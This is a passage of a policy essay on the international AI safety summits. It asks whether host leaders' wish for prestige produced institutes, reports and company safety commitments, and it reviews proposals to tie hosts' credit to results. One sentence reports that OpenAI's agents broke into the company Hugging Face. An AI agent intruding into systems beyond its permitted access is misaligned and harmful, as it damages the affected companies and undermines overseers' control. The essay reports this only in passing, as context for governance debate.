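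This explanation overlaps with the one about credit, because competition changes what investors and voters want to hear and therefore what a host can gain from a summit. In 2023 Sunak could present himself as the leader who took AI's dangers seriously. By 2025 a European president who did only that risked appearing to lead a country that had fallen behind.

The lists of endorsers fit poorly with the explanation that Galissaire and Underdal's law would suggest, which is the growth in membership. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. These 26 governments had already accepted a text that warned of catastrophic harm, so they had no fixed objection to such language. Of the 64 New Delhi endorsers that were not at Bletchley, 21 belong to the EU, whose AI Act sorts systems by level of risk, so they would probably not have refused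 to sign over the word "risk".

The rest of the world hadn't objected to the word "safe" either. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders welcomed a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the UN's members had adopted by consensus that March. Since so many governments accepted the word in 2024, the size of the group can't explain its absence from a text for 90 countries in 2026. A better explanation is that one or two powerful governments changed their position. The United States, which had sponsored the UN resolution under Biden, is the most likely candidate, though nobody has published evidence that it asked India to remove the word.

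A larger group may still prevent commitments that cost money or restrict companies, but its size doesn't explain why words that most of its members use at home are entirely absent.

### What each host could get credit for

The hosts of all four summits wanted prestige, but the summits in Britain and South Korea produced firmer texts than the later two. The desire for prestige therefore can't by itself explain why the later declarations were weaker.

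The hosts differed more in what earned them credit. Of the four results that a British insider had listed before Bletchley, only one concerned signatures, and it named only the United States and China. Those two signatures mattered more to Sunak than the total number of signatories. His summit was about the dangers of AI, so a declaration that named none would have made him look foolish. Macron mainly wanted investment, which did not depend on the declaration, so he could let the text lose substance without much harm to himself.

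Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* reported that Vaishnaw compared his summit with the one in Paris by number of signatories. In the model described earlier, he corresponds to a host whose credit comes almost entirely from breadth. Bologa thought the breadth of support was "by design", because the declaration's playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

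A host with a weak text will naturally talk about something else, so this reasoning risks being circular. A host's stated aims before the summit are therefore better evidence than its boasts afterwards. The British insider spoke before the summit, and French officials described their agenda months ahead. The evidence for India is much weaker. Vaishnaw's remarks about signatures came ten days after the revised draft, when the wording could no longer change, and they don't show that he was thinking about the number of signatures when officials wrote the draft.

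The early hosts' expertise may also have made a difference, and Velasco and colleagues thought later hosts might lack it. Britain had an institute testing models and could draft a passage on thresholds or evaluations with some confidence. It also co-chaired the Seoul summit, which produced the most specific text, but had no such role in Paris or New Delhi. With only four summits, nobody can separate the effect of losing British drafters from the effect of a change in what hosts hoped to gain.

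## Whether prestige supplied the political will

The best-known results of the early summits are not in the declarations. Britain set up an institute to test AI models, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on AI safety, and sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. Someone who finds the declarations empty can still value the summits for these results. If leaders' desire for credit led to them, it was useful even though it may have weakened the declarations.

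The claim that prestige supplied the political will is most convincing if we accept that leaders cared about AI safety. But leaders have little time, and voters rarely reward them for preventing a disaster, so they will usually put hospitals and taxes first unless working on AI safety benefits them soon. A summit brings foreign guests and an announcement within months. On this view, Sunak's interest in AI was real, and the prospect of credit made it worth acting on.

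### What a leader's backing buys

A project can get staff and money quickly when a leader has a personal stake in it. In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* says that the taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, following the model of the Covid vaccine taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Sunak saying it had "authority and agility". Officials who refuse to exempt such a body from the usual hiring or purchasing rules risk an argument with Downing Street.

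Leaders can also get company chiefs to talk to them. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Sunak, told Time that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but had none for OpenAI or Anthropic until 2023. Clifford knew the heads of the leading companies and thought he could connect them with the government. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that when three of them came to Downing Street in May 2023, they posed for photographs with Sunak before the talks began. The visit therefore gave Sunak publicity as well as a private discussion of the risks.

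Finally, a summit gives other people a deadline, because a minister due to speak in front of foreign counterparts has a good reason to ask officials what will be ready. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, called Britain's initiative a "forcing function" for the United States, which published its own AI policy just before the Bletchley summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first two summits as key occasions for governments to announce news about their institutes.

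A summit deadline may change only the date on which a government announces something it would have done anyway. Judging the summit's effect on the institute, the report and the company promises therefore requires knowing what existed beforehand, how much the summit enlarged or accelerated the work, and what happened after the leader who claimed credit left office.

### From the taskforce to the institute

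| Date | Step | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce | Sunak |
| June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit; Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair and it turns towards safety | Sunak |
| September 2023 | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | Sunak |
| November 2023 | It becomes the permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the summit's second day | Sunak |
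| By March 2026 | AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models | Starmer |
| October 2026 | The Treasury announces an additional £120 million | Burnham |

The summit cannot have caused the original £100 million, because the government announced the money six weeks before it announced the summit. The money was also not mainly for testing dangerous models. In its April press release, the government discussed "sovereign" British capability, higher productivity and better public services, and promised the first pilot projects within six months. It treated safety largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would adopt AI, although the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop.

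Ritchie and colleagues report that in June the government turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a reckless race to build artificial general intelligence. Sunak announced the summit the same month, so it is hard to tell whether one decision led to the other. He may have redirected the taskforce because he needed something to show at Bletchley Park. Or both decisions may have been responses to the same events, including the release of ChatGPT, two public letters about the dangers of AI and the company chiefs' visit. The second explanation seems more likely, since it also accounts for the summit.

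The summit did more to make the taskforce permanent. On 2 November the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a "permanent footing" for the taskforce, which had spent four months building its first team. A new prime minister would find it more awkward to close an institute that other governments have publicly welcomed than to close a temporary taskforce. According to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan welcomed this one, and Britain had already agreed partnerships with the American institute and Singapore's government. The approaching summit was probably also why the government moved so quickly, though no insider has described what would have happened without it.

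AISI grew most after Sunak left. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted dozens of researchers there. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and agreements giving it access to the major developers' models, according to the technology ministry, DSIT. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, puts its budget at £66 million a year, so two years of spending now exceed the taskforce's entire initial funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises another £120 million over an unspecified period.

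Labour prime ministers expanded a body that a Conservative had founded and boasted about, and Starmer had no AI summit of his own to host and refused to sign the declaration in Paris. This counts heavily against the strong version of the claim that prestige supplied the political will. Security concerns also explain the latest funding more plainly than prestige does. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects it with security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and with AI models' discovery of critical flaws in the programming language PHP, which led governments and companies to shut down websites two days before the announcement.

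A weaker version of the claim that prestige supplied the political will still holds, which is that someone had to benefit at the beginning. Sunak gave the taskforce its focus and made it permanent while he could still gain from doing so, and his successors inherited an institution worth expanding.

### Bengio's report and the summit calendar

Sunak proposed an international panel of AI experts in his Royal Society speech, a week before the Bletchley summit. Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau had already announced an international panel on AI in 2018, inspired by the UN's climate panel. It eventually became the Global Partnership on AI, which never produced a comparable report on the dangers of advanced systems. The two leaders' wish for credit was therefore not enough to produce such a report.

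The summits clearly sped up the report. Governments agreed to it at Bletchley Park, and Bengio's team published an interim version less than seven months later, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, in time for Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. By contrast, UN members agreed to create their own scientific panel in September 2024 and took well over a year to choose its members.

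Some of this difference has nothing to do with leaders. The UN had to satisfy almost every country in the world, while Britain could choose a chair and provide a secretariat itself. The subject also mattered, because researchers already had a large literature to summarise and did not have to negotiate what governments should do about it. The UN's climate panel shows that such work doesn't require a leaders' summit. Two international agencies founded it in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990.

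The first full edition of the report came out after Sunak lost office, and a second has followed. The report also survived the Paris summit, where the host gave it little prominence. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, had hoped that governments there would commit to continuing it in its existing form. Its survival probably owes more to Bengio, the other researchers and the British secretariat than to any later host's wish to be associated with it. But they got their mandate from Sunak's summit, and the later summits gave them deadlines.

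### The Seoul promises and the Paris deadline

The commitments companies made at Seoul had even more precedents. Seven American companies had made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. For these three companies, the promise to publish a framework added little.

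For others, the deadline seems to have mattered a great deal. Companies had nearly nine months to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of that month. Companies that had each decided independently to write a framework would have been unlikely to finish in the same few days.

According to a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six of the sixteen companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. If the three companies with earlier frameworks were among the six that succeeded, the Seoul promise produced at most three more complete frameworks by the deadline, plus some partial ones. That is a modest result, though these companies include some of the largest in the world.

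No leader was well placed to take credit when the frameworks came out. Sunak had lost office, and South Korea's parliament had impeached and suspended Yoon. Macron could have put the companies on stage, but none presented a framework at his event. Most of the companies published something anyway. A deadline can therefore influence companies even after the politicians who set it have stopped benefiting from it.

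Officials and researchers also kept pressing companies between the summits. Dennis and colleagues describe a November 2024 conference where companies reported on their progress. AISI organised it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dennis and her co-authors work, so they had an interest in finding it useful. Still, the companies shared detailed updates even though there was no head of government to impress.

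California has since passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so the practice no longer depends only on the Seoul promise. Britain still relies on voluntary commitments. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of a parliamentary committee, asked the AI minister whether these commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

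### What quieter processes produced

If the hope of credit was essential to getting leaders to act, processes that offered them less credit should have achieved less. The closest comparison is the Hiroshima AI process, which Japan started in May 2023 as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies. Officials did most of the work, out of public view. By 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders had approved a set of principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI.

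Like the Seoul commitments, the code is voluntary, and it covers much of the same ground, including testing for dangerous abilities and protecting models from theft. The main difference is that the Seoul companies promised to set risk thresholds in advance and to stop if they couldn't stay below them. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a system for companies to report how they were applying the code. About twenty organisations had filed reports by that spring.

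So a quieter process produced a comparable document in under six months, and regular reporting followed. This does not show that leaders are unnecessary. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, represented Hiroshima in parliament and had his own reasons to want a success named after the city. The officials may also have benefited from the rival summits, since they finished the code just before Bletchley and the OECD opened its reporting system three days before Paris.

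The Global Partnership on AI achieved less. It began in 2020 with 15 members and later had 29. Its experts wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but few people outside the field noticed them, and in 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. This fits the claim that prestige supplied the political will. But the partnership covered different subjects from the summits, and it did most of its work before ChatGPT, when voters and ministers paid far less attention to AI. A summit on frontier AI in 2020 might have had just as little effect.

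Safety institutes allow another comparison, because several governments founded them without hosting an AI summit. Araujo and colleagues collected these figures in 2024:

| Government | Funding for its institute or equivalent | Had it hosted an AI summit? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million | Yes |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up its AI Office | No |
| Canada | C$50 million | No |
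| Singapore | $37 million, set aside in 2022 | No |
| United States | $10 million for 2024–25 | No |

Britain, the first host, spent the most, as the political-will claim would predict, but it announced its £100 million before it decided to host, so hosting can't explain why it spent more than the others. Singapore had also set aside its money before any AI summit, for a centre that it later turned towards testing. The EU needed its office to enforce a law.

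The later history of the American institute is more suggestive. The Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV, puts its successor's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what AISI receives. The body has survived a change of president and new names but has not grown much. The United States was home to most of the companies and had more reason than Britain to test their models, so need alone doesn't determine how much a government spends. A leader's interest probably matters, but Burnham's could come from fear of an attack as easily as from a wish for prestige.

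### Whether hosts keep their promises better

A government that has staked its reputation on a summit might be expected to keep its promises better than its guests do. Older summits give some idea of how often governments keep such promises. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels graded the economic promises that G7 governments made at their summits from 1975 to 1989, and concluded that the governments had fulfilled about a third. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has graded commitments since the 1990s, finds average compliance of about three-quarters.

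These figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things as keeping a promise. The Toronto researchers give credit for taking the promised action, while the two economists looked at results, such as whether inflation fell. A government that funds an AI institute has complied by the first standard, but to meet the second it would have to show that AI became safer, which nobody knows how to measure.

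Neither average separates hosts from guests. Even if hosts kept their promises better, this might be because they wrote the text and included what they already planned to do. At the Bonn summit of 1978, guests kept their promises as well as the host did.

Climate conferences raise the same difficulty. In December 2020, eleven months before it hosted the UN conference in Glasgow, Britain promised to cut its emissions to 68 percent below their 1990 level by 2030. The promise was ambitious, and Britain was about to ask other countries for theirs. But its official climate advisers had recommended that figure the same month, and a climate law already required it to set demanding targets. The conference may have made ministers more willing to accept the advice, which is a smaller effect than supplying the will to act.

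### Officials, researchers and the fear of attack

The most serious alternative to the claim that prestige supplied the political will is that the drive came from other people and leaders merely adopted it. Ritchie and colleagues report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in May 2023 that Britain could lead an international summit. Clifford helped design the taskforce and then led the preparations for Bletchley. After Labour won the election, it asked him to write its AI plan, so the same adviser shaped policy under two parties that each claimed credit for it.

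Belfield instead attributes the new rules and institutes of 2023 and 2024 to governments' "profound national security concerns", above all that AI might help people make cyber or biological weapons. This explains why the United States, China and the EU all acted in the same period, although none of them was hosting an AI summit. It doesn't explain why Britain, which had fewer AI companies than the United States or China, started building a testing team so early.

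Andy Burnham's change of position on AI in November 2026 is the best-documented case of officials persuading a leader. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times' judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. Then a cyberattack disabled services at the welfare ministry, and AISI's directors wrote to him about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to MPs when he called for an international agreement.

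Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak on AI before he became a director of the institute. So the institute that Sunak made permanent at a summit later helped persuade Burnham to act, and de Zoete was involved both times. This suggests that an institution can create political will as well as result from it. It also partly supports the claim that prestige supplied the political will, because Sunak's wish for credit may have had effects long after he could benefit from them. But it makes Burnham's concern poor evidence that leaders act only for credit, even though he now hopes to put Manchester's name on a G20 agreement.

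Like prime ministers, officials and advisers have careers and reputations that depend on projects such as these summits. In her letter, Onwurah also questioned Clifford's plan to take what she called a "global lobbying role" with Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. His new job does not show why he helped to organise a summit three years earlier.

Officials could not have arranged all of the summit and the new body alone. The House of Lords had proposed a summit in 2018, and three prime ministers did not act on the proposal. Someone with Sunak's authority had to invite the Chinese government over his own party's objections and give the new body the right to bypass ordinary procedures. This is fairly good evidence that a leader was needed, but much weaker evidence that the leader had to want prestige, since Sunak was also interested in the technology and worried about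 its risks.

A further objection is that political will that depends on one leader getting credit ends when that leader leaves office. This objection applies to only some of the results. The governments' work on risk thresholds, which ministers had hoped to bring from Seoul to Paris, had no permanent staff and no host that wanted it. AISI had employees, a budget and contracts with companies by the time Sunak left office, and Bengio's report had a chair and a secretariat. The people who ran them could ask the next government for money and show what they had done with the earlier funding.

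Summits can also slow work down if officials save their proposals for the next one. Burnham has said that the world can't wait for the G20 leaders' meeting in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office has therefore set an earlier deadline, promising that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

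## Rules that could tie a host's credit to results

A new host can drop its predecessor's work because each host sets its own agenda and no permanent secretariat follows up. Several proposed rules would change this by making a host's reputation depend more on what happens after the summit. Hosts would have to accept these rules, though they have the most to lose from them.

### How Switzerland won the 2027 summit

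The fullest account of a handover comes from *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of Swiss government papers released under freedom of information law. In them, the ministry responsible for communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) told the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, that there was no formal process for choosing hosts. The previous, current and next hosts had begun to work together informally, and the current host had a say in who came next.

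Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who heads UVEK, had expressed interest in hosting a summit as early as Bletchley Park. At the Paris summit he suggested holding one in Geneva in 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*, but India became the host that year. Switzerland then had to persuade India to let it host in 2027, which other countries also wanted to do. The Swiss co-chaired one of India's working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum and asked friendly governments for support. A draft budget from December 2025 set aside 130,000 Swiss francs for the campaign, including an exhibition stand in New Delhi, but India had still not officially answered.

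On 19 February 2026, Guy Parmelin, that year's Swiss president, announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host the next one. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Modi and Lula were both present. Parmelin also named the United Arab Emirates as the host for 2028.

Switzerland therefore had something to announce sixteen months before its summit. The handover also gives the current host some power over its possible successors, because a government hoping to be chosen has a reason not to object to the declaration. Nobody has shown that Switzerland held back an objection in New Delhi, and since Rösti favours light regulation, he may not have had one.

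### What each rule would reward

Velasco and colleagues published their options a week before the Paris summit. Their version of the committee of hosts borrows from the Council of the EU, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme. Three summit hosts would do the same, and each would keep control of its own results. A host would get some credit for work that its successor finished. The drawbacks are slower planning, less room to respond to events and the risk that the largest of the three dominates. A host might refuse because it would have to share credit and listen to a predecessor defend an old subject.

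Such a committee might have continued the Seoul work on risk thresholds in Paris, since South Korea would have had a formal part in the planning. But South Korea was in a poor position to insist on anything while President Yoon was suspended, and the other two members would have been France and India, which let the subject drop.

A small secretariat would depend less on the politics of any one country. Velasco and colleagues prefer a core team that stays from one summit to the next while the host adds its own staff. The team could track commitments, so a host could not abandon one without the team noticing. The secretariat would need continuing funds, and governments would argue over where to put it. The OECD has the staff and experience, but China is not a member. A host might also dislike relying on officials who answer partly to other governments.

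Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the agenda into two tracks. A core group of countries would set the topics on advanced AI, and the host would choose those for a broader track on AI in the public interest. The host could still display its own priorities, but observers could compare the core track from year to year. The host would lose the chance to claim a new subject, which is one of the main attractions of hosting. Only core members could bid to host, and the suggested list of sixteen includes the Emirates but not Switzerland. Velasco and colleagues also recommend neutral venues, yet under these rules Geneva could not have hosted the 2027 summit unless the group had first admitted Switzerland.

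A public report on earlier pledges at the opening of each summit would go further than the progress reports that the Seoul organisers requested from a few participants. Governments would know, when they made a promise, that someone would read out the result a year later. The main drawback is that the host would begin the summit by embarrassing some of its guests. It might embarrass itself too, since most hosts have made promises at earlier summits. Governments could also protect themselves by promising only what they already planned to do, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The report would therefore have to record what each government had changed, as well as whether it had kept its promises.

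The same reasoning applies to investment totals, though Velasco and colleagues do not discuss them. An audit office or another independent body could check a total against the questions set out earlier for judging pledges and, a year later, publish how much investors had spent. Ministers would then gain more from announcing a smaller sum that lasted than a large one that shrank. Companies would object to revealing their contracts, and checking would take time that hosts rarely have, because pledges often arrive days before the event. Hosts would also object because a strict count could reduce the total they could announce, as it would have reduced Macron's.

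In the model of the host's choice, these rules change what the audience rewards. If they cut breadth's share of the credit from 0.9 to 0.7, the host would choose a depth of 3 instead of 1 and accept 70 endorsers instead of 90, without anyone having to impose a minimum depth. But if the rules also made hosting less rewarding overall, some leaders would stop offering to host. Velasco and colleagues similarly worry that standard procedures could weaken high-level commitment, which they think hosts' freedom to shape the summits helped to secure.

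Former hosts have more reason than future ones to support the rules, because a progress report or a committee would protect what they started. The current host can try to get the rules accepted by making them a condition of the handover. India could have done this when several countries wanted to host the 2027 summit, but there is no public sign that it asked Switzerland to accept any such condition.

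### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government wants it to produce partnerships and initiatives that continue to have an effect afterwards, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, which would mean at the summit in the Emirates. No previous host seems to have planned its declaration as a draft for the next summit. Some of Switzerland's credit would then depend on the result in 2028, but nothing obliges the Emirates to go along with the plan.

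Switzerland has its own reasons to want continuity. In their papers, UVEK and EDA warned that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of its digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that other places, particularly in the Gulf, were competing to attract international organisations. American policy was also shrinking international offices in the city. A lasting process based in Geneva would do far more to address these problems than a one-off event. Switzerland may therefore be the host with the least reason to refuse a secretariat, provided it is in Geneva. Other governments could reasonably suspect that such a proposal puts Geneva's interests first.

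The Swiss also want to attract business. In September 2026 Rösti put the country's appeal to AI companies ahead of progress in international cooperation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. Moneycab's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* reports that two months earlier he had said he would regret it if the summit focused mainly on risks. His position on this resembles Macron's, though his budget is much smaller.

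Switzerland will mostly invite ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government. Rösti has said publicly that this will make concrete results easier to achieve. The reason given in the internal papers was money, since inviting leaders would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. The two ministries accepted that leaders attract more attention, but thought this would matter less in Switzerland than in a country with a powerful president. They added that Seoul had already been a ministers' summit, which was only partly true because leaders had met there by video.

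This fits the political-will claim's prediction that leaders who expect little personal credit will put less into a summit. The Swiss presidency rotates every year among the seven members of the Federal Council, so no politician can gain as much as Sunak or Macron could. The Swiss government still campaigned for over a year to host, so national prestige was apparently enough to produce a summit, though not an expensive one.

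### Six million francs and the sponsors

The government expects the core summit to cost about 6 million francs. It estimates that the Bletchley Park summit cost about 43 million and the Paris summit about 11 million. Holding the event next to AI for Good, a large annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva, should save money on logistics and side events.

The organisers' draft budget of December 2025 came to 5.4 million francs, including a reserve. It allotted 575,000 francs to communication and visibility and 85,000 to working group meetings, less than to the campaign to become host. These figures understate spending on substance, because officials' salaries pay for most of that work and are not in those lines. The draft has no line for following up the results after June 2027, and a progress report would need one.

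Sponsors were to provide much of the money. By December 2025 cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million francs, some of it only orally. A "Gold" partner giving at least 250,000 francs would get a place on a panel in the official programme, six admissions to the core summit and two seats at a VIP dinner. Even a 5,000-franc sponsor would get one admission, although the core summit is by invitation only.

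In August 2026 the government announced that financial contributions would give sponsors no influence over the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* describes this as a ban on "undue influence". The rule protects the declaration better than the discussion around it. A company can't pay to change the ministers' text, but it can still buy a panel seat that a critic without 250,000 francs may not be able to get. It is also unclear whether the organisers changed the sponsorship packages after announcing the rule.

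Groups can influence a summit without giving money. The industry association digitalswitzerland, an official partner of the summit, is drafting a national action plan on AI with public consultation. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* calls the plan "an instrumental tool in shaping an impactful agenda" for the event. The wording is promotional, and consulting an industry is normal, but a rule about financial contributions doesn't cover this kind of influence. A rule requiring the host to publish who proposed each agenda item would cover it.

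The Swiss Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations. She is a physicist who directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She has run an organisation in which many governments fund work that takes decades, and she does not need votes, both of which are useful for a summit that is supposed to have lasting results. But France also put someone from outside electoral politics, Anne Bouverot, in charge, and she still worked to Macron's agenda. The Federal Council set the direction on the day it appointed Gianotti and gave her the task of "implementing the defined objectives", according to its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

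### Parliament asks for more

The AI incidents of summer 2026 and the companies' calls for a slower pace did not at first change Rösti's position. In September he told Blick that he did not want to stifle innovation. He welcomed the companies' decision to slow down as a sign that they were managing the risks themselves.

Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that in October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, demanded that the 2027 Geneva AI summit concentrate on extreme risks. They said that being a good host was not enough, and asked for more resources, an explicit target, and results that others could verify instead of non-binding declarations of intent.

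Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards for the most capable models and to support a network that provides independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that the Federal Council said in November it was willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons. The National Council had not yet voted, and a motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it.

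Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who supports the motions, believes the government has become more ambitious. In his 25 November column for Inside IT, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, he wrote that it had hesitated at first but now spoke more boldly about the summit. However, he has an interest in presenting his initiative as a success, and the official motto and priorities had not changed. Accepting a motion to work towards standards is also easier than getting the United States and China to agree to them.

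Still, the motions may do more to tie the host to a result than any of the proposals for the summit series. If they pass, members of parliament can ask Rösti in July 2027 what he did about minimum standards, and pointing to a long list of signatories would not answer the question. The motions could also help Swiss negotiators in the way Putnam described, by letting them tell other governments that an empty text would cause trouble at home.

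### The Emirates in 2028, and other places to announce things

The hosts named the Emirates as the 2028 host in February 2026, giving the two years' notice that Velasco and colleagues had recommended, but they didn't hold the recommended vote between competing bids. Little is publicly known yet about the Emirates' plans. Their rulers don't face competitive national elections, so they will probably care more about investors and other governments than about voters. They also have a large investment business to promote, including MGX, the fund behind the biggest pledge in Paris. An independent check on investment totals might therefore be both more important and harder to get in 2028 than in Geneva.

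A leader who finds the rules of the summit series too strict can also go elsewhere. On 9 November 2026 Macron held a remote meeting and announced a call for independent evaluations and better reporting of incidents. Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell’AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Burnham joined the meeting and promoted his own plans for the G20. Four days later EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) lists the G7, the G20 and the UN, but not Geneva, as the forums that António Costa, the president of the European Council, named for international work on safety.

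Two former hosts of the AI summits are thus seeking credit for AI safety outside the series, seven months before its next meeting. A progress report in Geneva that covered only the summits' own declarations would miss these newer promises. A report that included them would need cooperation from Burnham and from a new French government. Burnham might prefer to announce progress at his own G20 summit. Macron's term ends in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, and his successor may expect little credit for reporting on Macron's call.
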